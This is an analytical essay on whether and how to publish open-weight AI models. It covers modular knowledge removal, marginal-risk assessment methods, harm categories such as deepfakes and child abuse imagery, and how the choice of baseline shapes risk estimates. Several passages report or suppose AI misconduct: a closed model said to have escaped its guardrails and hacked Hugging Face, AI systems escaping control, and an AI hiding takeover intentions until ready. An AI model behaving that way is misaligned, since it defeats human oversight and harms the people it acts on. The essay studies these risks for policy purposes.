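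Amodei points to a newer method described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic. The method adds a small module to a model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about virology, training always updates the virology module but updates the shared part of the model only some of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in that module, and deleting the module removes much of that knowledge. A developer could keep the complete model for vetted customers and publish a version without the module.

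In tests on a model with 800 million parameters, this worked about as well as leaving the subject out of the training data, and a small amount of fine-tuning did not easily restore the knowledge. The separation became cleaner in larger models, up to 5 billion parameters, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 600 times larger than the largest of these. Roland and colleagues also tested only an attacker with limited data, and they expect that one with more data could recover some of the knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which have many specialised parts and use only some of them at a time.

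Imperfect safeguards may still be worth having. The essay on amateur weapon-making gives a rough guess that filtering or unlearning could cut the risk by a factor of two or three. DNA screening would probably reduce the risk more, according to the essay, at least until models can help design new weapons.

### Leaks, burdens and rivals

Supporters of open release reply that closed models can also be misused or stolen, and can fail on their own. In July 2026 a closed OpenAI model escaped its guardrails and hacked Hugging Face, and keeping its weights private did not prevent this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company had permanently deactivated the model. The incident is good evidence that closed models also need testing, as Amodei proposes, but it doesn't show that publishing weights is equally safe.

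Critics also reply that testing rules would favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and assessors. Seger and colleagues themselves warn that the industry could capture its regulators. Mowshowitz answers that most proposals impose costs only on the leading companies. This is fair for direct costs, but small companies also depend on large open models trained by others. Harry Godfrey, whose Little Tech Association represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). A testing rule that stopped the release of the next Kimi model could hurt the same companies, even if their own models were exempt.

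The hardest objection to answer is that one country's restraint may change little. If American developers hold back a model and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one three months later, the restraint has delayed public access to that capability by three months. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and that the Chinese government would have to agree, but thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because a pandemic would threaten China too. That hope is reasonable, but the need for China's agreement makes the proposal much harder to carry out than a domestic law.

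Anthropic would gain from much of what Amodei recommends. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would weaken Chinese developers that offer cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's models. But Amodei opposes the ban on Chinese open-weight models, a measure that would probably have helped the company most directly. Seger and colleagues, who worked mostly at universities and research institutes, also made much the same argument in 2023, before the rivalry with Moonshot.

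## The case for judging releases by the risk they add

Under Amodei's proposal, safety test results would help determine whether a developer may publish a model. Some researchers think testing the model is not enough, because a dangerous ability may add little to what people can already do without it. They want release decisions to be based on evidence of marginal risk, with no presumption for openness or restriction.

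Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and eight co-authors argued for judging releases by the risk they add, or marginal risk, in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Policymakers were then considering requiring licences for large models and making developers liable for whatever other people did with them. The group expected such rules to hurt open developers most, since nobody can control what people do with downloaded weights. They called marginal risk "the critical question" and found little evidence about it.

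### The six steps

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for assessing the risk that releasing a model adds. They based it on threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. Spear phishing, in which a scammer writes an email tailored to one victim, shows how the steps work.

An assessor first identifies the threat, meaning who would send the phishing emails, what resources they would have, and how they would use the model. A lone fraudster and a state intelligence service are different threats. In the next two steps, the assessor describes the world without open models by finding out how much harm phishing already does and then what already stops it, such as spam filters, warnings built into operating systems and laws against fraud.

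The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk. A model that writes convincing phishing emails adds little if the usual filters still catch them, or if a closed model would have written the same emails. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed model would refuse, since its safeguards can fail. Phishing is hard for any safeguard to spot because the text can pass for ordinary marketing and only the link is malicious. One advantage of a closed model is that its provider may notice a customer who writes thousands of such emails.

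In the fifth step, the assessor considers how easily people could improve defences against the added risk. For example, email companies might build better filters, perhaps with the help of open models. Finally, the assessor states the assumptions behind the result, such as how fast models will improve, how cheap they will be to run and how quickly scammers will adapt.

Under this method, showing that a model can do something dangerous is not enough to conclude that publishing it is dangerous, though people often argue this way. For instance, researchers had found that open language models could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information was on the internet. They cited two studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to it compared with a web search, although both tested models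 that are now very old.

### Seven studies of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse that people had linked to open models. They marked whether each study covered each step fully, partly or not at all.

| Misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | New defences | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
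| Spear phishing | Fully | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Cyberattacks | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Disinformation | Fully | Partly | No | No | Partly | Fully |
| Biological weapons | Fully | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Voice-cloning scams | Fully | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Altered intimate images | Fully | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Child sexual abuse images | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully |

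The one complete study, by Thiel and colleagues, looked at computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. Photorealistic ones still made up less than 1% of the material on forums devoted to sharing abuse images. But most of the generated images came from versions of Stable Diffusion, and users had disabled its watermarks. A surge of such images would make it harder for moderators and police to find real children who needed help.

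The other six studies left out something important. Gopal and colleagues, who wrote about biological weapons, did not compare open models with the internet or check whether users could get the same help from closed models by bypassing their safeguards. Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but Kapoor and colleagues think that running fake accounts and evading moderators probably costs more than writing, which would make those savings less important.

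"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" stresses that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. Such a study does not, by itself, show that open models add risk, but it does not show that they add none either. That second point is easy to forget when someone quotes the paper's finding that six of the seven studies it assessed were incomplete. The finding is also a poor guide to misuse research in general, because it rests on one hand-picked study for each kind of harm.

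Seger and colleagues got a low mark for giving no evidence that open models had contributed to real cyberattacks, which seems a little unfair because their main argument was about more capable models that did not exist yet. Some of Kapoor's co-authors worked for organisations that publish, host or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative.

### Software flaws and intimate images

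Kapoor and colleagues also made two preliminary assessments of their own, which came out very differently. Both describe the models of early 2024.

Automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws, long predates language models. Hackers already had free toolkits such as Metasploit, as well as fuzzers, which feed odd inputs to other programs until something breaks. Defenders have to deal with every usable flaw because an attacker needs only one. But they can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that a single flaw does not expose everything.

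Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with an open model. Keeping models closed would not obviously have helped. When they showed the same faulty code to ChatGPT and to the open model Llama 2, both found the flaw, and a provider that received such a request could not easily tell an attacker from a programmer checking their own work. Defenders were meanwhile using language models to extend the coverage of a popular fuzzer. The marginal risk therefore looked low. This conclusion assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools. It also assumed that more capable models would not upset the balance between attack and defence, and models have since become far better at hacking.

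The other assessment covered sexual images altered to show someone without their consent. This abuse was also old. People had long used Photoshop for it, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used earlier AI techniques to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Social media platforms could remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinated removals across platforms, but the software for making them ran on ordinary computers and had already spread widely.

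Open models had clearly made this worse. Users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shared that model, people with no skill could use it. A closed developer could restrict such requests, but users of open models easily got round the restrictions. Several incidents had already harmed real people. New defences looked weak because many of the models could run on a phone and people could share the images through anonymous or encrypted channels. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable.

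The evidence of marginal risk explains the different results much better than existing risk does, since both abuses were well established before open models. Researchers could point to victims of altered images but not to break-ins, and a closed service could restrict the images more easily than bug-hunting, which has many honest uses. Break-ins are also easier to defend against. A company can use a bug-finding model to repair its own software before an attacker exploits the flaws, but a woman whose face appears in a fake image gains nothing from having the model that made it.

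High marginal risk does not always mean that developers should withhold weights. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop image models from spreading, and preferred action against models tailored for abuse and against people who distributed the resulting images. Stanford HAI pointed out that the licensing proposals of 2023 were poorly suited to this problem because they covered models that take a great deal of computing to train, and image models take much less.

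### Monitoring without restricting

The US government adopted this approach in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), a report that President Biden had requested by executive order. The agency received 332 public comments, and commenters generally agreed that it was right to assess marginal risks and benefits.

NTIA applied a stricter definition than Kapoor's group, which let an assessor choose among several baselines. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from search engines, other existing technology and smaller AI models. For decisions about restricting a future model, the risk also had to exceed that of the open models already in circulation, because no restriction could recall those.

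NTIA found few harms for which open models clearly added risk. According to the agency, no model available in 2024, open or closed, gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than the internet did. The added risk of cyberattacks was unclear. Political deepfakes were a real problem, but people could make them with closed models too, as someone did in January 2024 to imitate President Biden's voice in calls to New Hampshire voters. For sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, however, the agency found that open models added risk compared with both closed models and older technology. But most of the models responsible, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its 860 million parameters, were too small for the report's own definition, which covered models with at least tens of billions.

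NTIA weighed three policies. The first was to restrict the release of some weights, which might keep dangerous biological tools from attackers and slow rival states. But restrictions would hamper safety research, might drive investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters thought restrictions would violate the constitutional right to free speech. The second policy was to accept openness or actively promote it, for example with subsidies. This would burden developers least but leave the government less able to understand new risks or prepare for them.

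The agency chose the remaining policy, monitoring the models without restricting them for now. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. Monitoring would cost the government and companies money, but it would allow time to hire experts and learn what to look for.

An example in the report's appendix shows how the thresholds might work for a model that helps people make a weapon. Officials would track how much education a person needs to succeed with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a specialised master's degree could succeed using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal limits, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the materials were already heavily regulated, the government would do nothing in that case, but it would restrict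 the models if hobbyists or average adults could also succeed. The response to the same model could therefore depend on the defences around it.

The plan depends on officials detecting risks early enough. NTIA wanted them to use closed models to anticipate what open ones would soon be able to do, and it called the lag between the two the "policymaking runway". By Raschka's measure, the leading Chinese open models are now about three months behind the leading closed ones. That leaves a government very little time to gather evidence, decide that a model has crossed a threshold and impose a restriction. The agency admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. It also warned that the evidence for a restriction might emerge only after developers had released the dangerous models.

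### Benefits, surprises and takeover

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot weigh risks against benefits and ignores what society loses when a developer does not publish. The evidence on benefits was also thin. Nobody had properly measured how much open models lowered costs or widened choice, and they asked competition regulators to find out.

NTIA considered marginal benefits alongside marginal risks, but concluded that models were changing too fast to say which were greater. It would restrict access only where the risks substantially outweighed the benefits, so in a close case the weights would stay public. This choice is defensible, but it reflects a preference for openness and does not follow from evidence about risk.

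The method also misses risks that nobody has thought of, because an assessor has to start by naming a threat. NTIA observed that openness tends to lead to more new uses of a technology, good and bad, and that technical tests cannot reveal them all in advance. Since a release cannot be undone, unknown risks count somewhat against it, even if nobody can say by how much.

A footnote excludes "speculative AI takeover scenarios", so a reassuring result from the six steps leaves out the harm that matters most to someone who mainly fears that AI systems will escape human control. Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control out of their list of risks, but for a reason that fits the method. They found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

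### Acting before the evidence is in

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that a high standard of evidence tends to delay action. They quote the investor Martin Casado, who wanted to keep existing rules until people understood the marginal risks of AI, and compare such appeals to tobacco and fossil fuel companies' use of scientific uncertainty to put off regulation. They also argue that the evidence is skewed: companies disclose what suits them, researchers study what they can easily measure, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

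The objection is especially strong for open weights, because developers go on making irreversible releases while researchers gather evidence.

A demand for evidence can also become a presumption in favor of release. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. If tests of a model were inconclusive, the commentator would allow its release, but Özcan and colleagues would not, because they put the burden of proof on the developer. Applying the six steps more carefully cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about how to act without conclusive evidence.

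Casper and colleagues themselves answer part of the objection. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, since these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, such as registering powerful models with the government, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

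People who want to judge releases by marginal risk can accept most of this. NTIA recommended audits, mandatory if necessary, and testing some models before release. Even the AI Frontiers commentator would let governments require outside evaluation before release. But some of the fifteen rules suit closed models better. The developer of an open model can say little about how people use private copies, and users can remove the labels that mark its output as AI-generated.

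How long it is safe to wait depends on the harm. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander argues that people should spend political effort on prevention only when waiting for a first serious incident would be too late. On this view, preventing hacking can wait, because governments would react to costly break-ins long before the internet collapsed. He thinks preventing bioterrorism can probably wait too, because AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and a few deaths from an AI-assisted attack would be enough to bring on a ban. He acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack as a warning.

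Another problem, which the essay does not address, is that a ban after the first attack would not remove models people had already downloaded. Waiting is therefore safe only if none of those models can help with a much worse attack.

Alexander thinks waiting would be too late in the case of AI takeover, because an AI system planning one would hide its intentions until it was ready. But Alexander sees this as a reason to prepare for takeover in general and stays neutral on open weights. Alexander estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. If the closed models were safe, they could help people prepare for dangerous open ones.

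To allow for the uncertainty, Tse and colleagues propose that tests trigger precautions at a lower level of dangerous ability for an open model than for a closed one, because a closed model's developer can still rely on filters and restricted access after release.

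## Which harms each side is counting

Before a developer can set a threshold for dangerous abilities, it has to decide which dangers to test for. People in the open-weight dispute worry about at least seven kinds of harm, and most care far more about one or two than the rest. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that the harms also grow in different ways. A second model that can help a terrorist may add little if the terrorist already has the first, but bad medical advice does more damage as more people receive it.

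| Harm | Who puts it first | What open weights change | What it mainly grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty misuse, such as a biological weapon | Seger and colleagues; many AI companies' safety policies | Attackers can remove refusals and work unobserved | The most capable attacker the model helps |
| Cyberattack | US officials who considered banning Chinese models | Attackers and defenders both get the model, and no provider is watching | The most capable attacker for sabotage; the number of users for everyday crime |
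| Sexual images and fraud | Child-protection groups and researchers who study deepfakes | Users can adapt a model to imitate a particular person and share the result | The number of users |
| Accidents affecting ordinary users | Seldom put first; Williams and colleagues raise it | The developer cannot repair copies | The number of users |
| Loss of control | People who mainly fear an AI takeover | Nobody can switch off every copy, but outsiders can study the model | The number of risky models |
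| State military power | Amodei | Little for a state with strong models of its own, more for one without | The most capable model a state can get |
| Structural risk | Signatories of the July 2026 letter | Customers depend less on a few providers | The number of users and organisations that rely on the same supplier |

### How each harm grows

Williams and colleagues were writing about companies that weaken their safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones, but their reasoning also applies to publishing weights. A developer may argue that its model adds no risk because a similar one is already available. For deliberate misuse, this holds only if attackers have heard of the earlier model, know it can help them, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt the last condition, since attackers can sometimes do more harm with two models that have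 different strengths than with either alone.

The argument is weaker for accidents. Williams and colleagues list models that give harmful health advice, assist suicide attempts or bring on psychosis-like symptoms. Each additional user is exposed to these risks, so a mediocre chatbot with millions of users may hurt more people than a more capable model that few can run. A new release raises the total harm if it attracts people who did not use AI before, or draws users away from a safer model.

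For loss of control, Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control, and note that two such models could double the probability. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of ten models escapes is about 9.6%. The danger could grow faster if escaped systems exchanged code or made each other's behaviour worse. The 1% is only an illustration, and open weights make the total risk harder to calculate because thousands of people can fine-tune the same model, and it is unclear how far each version counts as a separate chance of failure. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely.

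State military power hardly depends on the number of models. Amodei puts the fear of such power first in his statement on Anthropic's website, but he calls open weights irrelevant to it. That is convincing for China, which trains strong models of its own, but less so for a country that can't train a strong model but could download one. Even Chinese military researchers allegedly found a use for Meta's published models.

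Structural risk is the one category of risk that many people expect open release to reduce. The July letter's signatories think more open models mean less dependence on a few companies. Amodei concedes that AI tends to concentrate power, but thinks open weights merely shift that power to whoever has the most computing capacity and chips, according to Fortune (2026). Both claims can be true, because anyone can download the largest open models, which weakens the companies that sell access to closed ones, but most users still have to rent the hardware from a cloud company.

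Each harm therefore has to be judged largely on its own. If a developer publishes the tenth open model of roughly the same ability, the release barely changes what a skilled terrorist can do, but it may expose new users to accidents, and it adds another model that could escape control. It probably also gives customers a slightly better choice of supplier.

### Different threats under one label

A single row of the table can cover several threats. "Cybersecurity" includes phishing by fraudsters, ransomware attacks on hospitals, and state sabotage of power grids. A fraudster needs to send thousands of messages, which a closed service might notice. A state's hackers may need only one unknown flaw. They would value the secrecy of running a model on their own machines, but they also have other ways to find flaws. Defences also differ. Spam filters help against phishing, while a power company needs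 to repair its software.

Company safety policies often combine two questions about hacking. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google and OpenAI, testers typically ask whether a model could enable new attacks that get past current defences, or whether it could greatly reduce the skill needed for a sophisticated attack. A model may make beginners competent hackers without helping experts, so a claim that it does not raise cyber risk could be right only about the risk from experts.

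The forum draws a similar distinction between helping people with little or moderate skill to make a known chemical weapon and helping highly skilled people to develop a new biological one. A good result on a test for one of these risks would not be reassuring about the other.

### Who the attacker is

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that testers should describe the attacker they have in mind before they test a model. Zhang proposes six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time.

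These attributes can change how much a test result matters. A test might show that a model can bring a beginner up to the level of a biology graduate. That would matter a great deal if the attacker were one person with a few months and a small budget, but very little if it were a state laboratory that already employs graduates. A different model might save that laboratory a year of research and still be useless to the beginner, who could not carry out its instructions.

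Zhang draws on some quite specific categories. The research organisation RAND sorts those who might steal model weights into five levels, from amateurs to the most capable state hackers. The second level includes a single person proficient in information security, with a few weeks and up to $10,000 to spend.

AI companies are often much vaguer about who the attacker might be. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. The coding company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without explaining the terms. Anthropic described who might make chemical or biological weapons but not who might carry out cyberattacks, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attackers in either area. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and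 MiniMax, have mostly not published such descriptions. This gap is worrying because they cannot add a filter to weights they have already released if they imagined the wrong attacker.

Open weights also help some attackers more than others. A well-funded state can build its own tools or steal a closed model. The people who gain most are probably those who would give up if a closed service refused to help them, but who can run an open model or pay someone else to.

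Zhang considers only cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. An attacker making sexual images may need almost none of the six attributes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes schools where students used "nudify" apps to make classmates in photos appear naked. In South Korea, sexual deepfakes spread through more than 200 schools, universities and military units in 2024. Teenagers made up over 80% of the people police arrested, according to *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse.

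### Sexual images of adults

Biological attacks and AI takeover are predicted harms, but fake sexual images have already harmed many people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The report also lists scams and blackmail among the uses of fake content.

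Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models had added considerably to this abuse. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable versions of image models that people had adapted to depict identifiable individuals. Most were on Civitai, a website for sharing image and video models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the roughly 2,000 versions that the researchers examined in detail, 96% targeted women.

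Many of the descriptions hinted at sexual use, but some of these models may have had other purposes. Downloads are also a poor measure of harm, since one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of images. Hawkins and colleagues could count only public models, so they missed any that people shared privately.

The same pattern is appearing in video. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared ten popular families of open-weight video models. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for about 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai that the researchers could attribute to these models. It also accounted for about 91% of the other videos, so the 94% figure mostly reflects Wan's dominance of the site. The difference was larger on Reddit, where Wan made up 40% of search results for these models in sexual forums and 16% in general ones. The study did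 not include closed models, and it used sexual videos in general as a proxy for videos of people who had not consented.

Kamachee and colleagues' account of two image generators gives better evidence that release matters. OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a closed service. It filtered the training data, blocked prompts and suspended suspicious users. Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. Some people got past OpenAI's safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale. Adapted versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for doing so. The two developers also differed in how carefully they filtered their data, so openness does not fully explain the difference.

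The problem predates 2022. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) traces nearly 200 nudifying programs to open-source face-swapping models, which have been available since 2017. Newer open models made the abuse easier and the fakes more realistic.

### Child sexual abuse material

IWF's analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before. They found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 they found in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

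The number of videos rose enormously, but the total number of images and videos rose much less. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 for 2024 and 2025 together, which implies about 7,000 in 2024 and an increase of roughly 15% in 2025. Still images seem to have become less common in 2025 as offenders turned to video, a change IWF's analysts also noticed. IWF cautions that its totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. AI material is also still a small part of the problem. It appeared in 491 reports in 2025, while IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images of all kinds, according to Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

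Children are reporting more sexual images of themselves that they believe are fake. Report Remove is a British service that helps people under 18 get sexual images of themselves taken off the internet. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. These images may come from any kind of editing tool, including open and closed AI models.

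Offenders clearly prefer open models, which IWF calls their "tool of choice". They can run these models offline, without moderation and without leaving records on a company's servers. Some dark web forums ban members who try to use cloud services to make abuse images, because the company might trace them. In December 2025, analysts found 202 adapted models on a single forum, some trained on images of known victims. A survivor's childhood images can therefore be used to produce new abuse images decades later, and nobody can withdraw the model that makes them.

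This evidence comes from monitoring forums, so it is a better guide to what dedicated offenders prefer than to how much of the material open models produced. IWF suggests that the open video models released in 2025 "may also have contributed" to the rise in videos, which seems likely given how quickly offenders adopted them.

### The same abuse on a closed service

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in real photos. xAI ran Grok on its own servers, so it could monitor and block requests. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok still created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

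The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated a higher total of 3 million sexualised images from Grok in eleven days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It checked a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to the 4.6 million that Grok generated. The estimate for children is therefore based on about 100 images in the sample.

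These 23,000 images can't be compared directly with the 8,029 items that IWF found in a year, so the two figures don't show that closed services are worse. IWF counts material that its analysts have found and judged illegal, while the Grok figure is an estimate of everything one service produced, and an image can be "sexualised" without meeting IWF's legal test. Much of what offenders make with open models also never leaves their own computers or private groups, so IWF's analysts may never find it.

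The comparison shows that a closed service protects people only if its owner uses the controls it has. X restricted the feature on 14 January, more than two weeks after the requests began, and the separate Grok app reportedly kept producing undressed images of people. OpenAI had blocked many such requests on DALL-E 2 from the start. But X could restrict Grok for everyone at once, which no company can do with the adapted models on a dark web forum.

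The two kinds of service also attract different people. Grok's users made their requests in public on a mainstream website, whereas the forum members avoid any service that might identify them. Tighter rules for companies like xAI would probably stop many casual abusers but hardly affect the forums. Withholding the weights of new image and video models would hinder the forums more, although members could keep using the models they already have.

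### Harms that drop off the list

Suppose one developer wants to publish a small video generator and another a large language model that can provide detailed information about viruses. An assessor who counts only catastrophes would readily approve the video generator, while one who counts only harms that have already happened would approve the language model. Even if both assessors used careful methods, their choice of which harms to count would determine the result.

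The July letter, in the copy that Microsoft posted, calls for protections tied to demonstrated harms. Sexual images are the best-demonstrated harm of open weights, yet neither the letter nor Amodei's reply mentions them. The omission is understandable because both sides were arguing about large language models, but it means neither the letter's case for openness nor Amodei's proposed tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks would settle whether a company should publish an image model.

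Size limits can have the same effect. For example, the definition used in the US government's 2024 report excluded small image generators. The report, NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, acknowledged that size may be a poor guide to performance, especially for models that make images or video.

Company safety policies leave out most categories on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum explains that these policies suit harms that are severe and large in scale, have a credible cause, could happen suddenly or irreversibly, and become more likely because of the model. "Large in scale" typically means serious harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage. The Forum's members all have policies covering at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous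 ways. Deepfake abuse is unlikely to qualify, because it harms its victims one at a time, even if there are millions of them. Structural risk is not one of the three areas, so a developer gets no credit under such a policy for making customers less dependent on a few suppliers.

A short list of catastrophic risks makes sense because a company that treated every harm as a possible catastrophe would have little attention left for the worst ones. The forum adds that many developers handle other risks through broader policies. But an open-weight developer can do little under those policies after it publishes a model's weights, so it needs to consider deepfakes and fraud before release, even if its catastrophic-risk policy does not mention them.

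## How the choice of baseline changes the answer

After deciding which harms to count, an assessor must choose a baseline to compare the release with. Marginal risk is the risk with the release minus the risk under that baseline, so the choice of baseline can change the answer.

### The baselines in use

Seven baselines come up often in arguments about open weights.

| Baseline | What people would have without the release | Main weakness |
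|---|---|---|
| Web search | Search engines, textbooks and other tools older than modern AI | Ignores the AI models people already use |
| 2023 technology | Those tools and the much weaker AI models of 2023 | Harder to recreate in a test each year |
| Closed model with working safeguards | The same model through a service that refuses harmful requests | Safeguards often fail |
| Closed model whose safeguards fail | The same model through a service that attackers can trick | The provider may still fix the fault or ban them |
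| Best existing open model | The strongest weights anyone can already download | Rises with each more capable release |
| Open model expected next | An equally capable model from another developer, some months later | Depends on a forecast |
| Delayed release | The same model at a later date | Helps only if others use the time |

According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of how much a model helps people with biological, chemical or cyber tasks typically use what those people could find on the internet as the baseline. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers make a similar comparison, looking for risks beyond those that society already knows from search engines and other earlier technologies.

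Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. Two companies could therefore both report a small increase in risk while measuring different things.

Kapoor and colleagues warn that a closed model's safeguards can fail. If attackers can already get around those safeguards, publishing the model's weights adds less to what they can do.

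A delayed release is the natural baseline for a developer that intends to publish and is deciding when. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages because of its possible harmful uses, according to Tse and colleagues. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then more people got access, and Zhipu published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. On any given day, Zhipu's alternative to publishing the weights was probably to publish them later, rather than never.

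A single test result can be compared with several baselines. In August 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting needed for dangerous biology. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, whose weights were already public. Compared with any of these models, gpt-oss seemed to add very little. But the best models on the test, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A model that performs at that level could considerably help an amateur who would otherwise have only a search engine.

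Such comparisons are fair only if testers treat both models alike. Tse and colleagues want testers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning. A developer that tested its new model with refusals intact but an older rival with refusals removed would make the new model look safer than it is.

### One release, several answers

An example with invented numbers shows how far the answers can diverge. Each percentage is the yearly chance of a serious attack when people have the tools in that row.

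| Tools available | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase once the new model is out |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1.0% | 1.0 points |
| Closed models only | 1.2% | 0.8 points |
| Closed models and existing open models | 1.8% | 0.2 points |
| All of these and the new open model | 2.0% | – |

All three increases are correct. AI as a whole has added 1.0 points, of which 0.2 come from closed models, 0.6 from existing open models and 0.2 from the new release. All the open models together account for 0.8 points. A developer deciding whether to publish the new model can change the risk by only 0.2 points, because the other models would remain available either way.

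A critic who told this developer that its model would add 1.0 points would be including the effects of other companies' work. A government is usually choosing a rule for many releases, so a supporter who told it that open weights add only 0.2 points would understate the effect. But even a strict new rule could not undo the 0.6 points from existing open models.

The closed-model figure depends on how well safeguards work. If attackers regularly got past them, the yearly chance of an attack with only closed models available might be 1.6% instead of 1.2%. Open models would then add 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.8, even though they would be just as dangerous as before. An unsafe release can therefore have a low marginal risk because closed models are risky too.

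Suppose another developer will publish an equally capable open model in five months, whether or not this one is released. The new release then brings the extra risk forward by five months. It adds 0.2 × 5/12, or about 0.08 points, in its first year and nothing after that. The benefits shrink in the same proportion, because users would have had an equivalent model five months later anyway.

This calculation depends on the accuracy of the forecast. If there is an even chance that the rival model does not appear that year, the expected addition is about 0.14 points, halfway between 0.08 and 0.2. A developer that wants to publish has an incentive to predict that its rivals will release soon. A forecast of five months is not absurd, since open models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months, but a general trend does not show that a particular company will release a particular set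 of weights.

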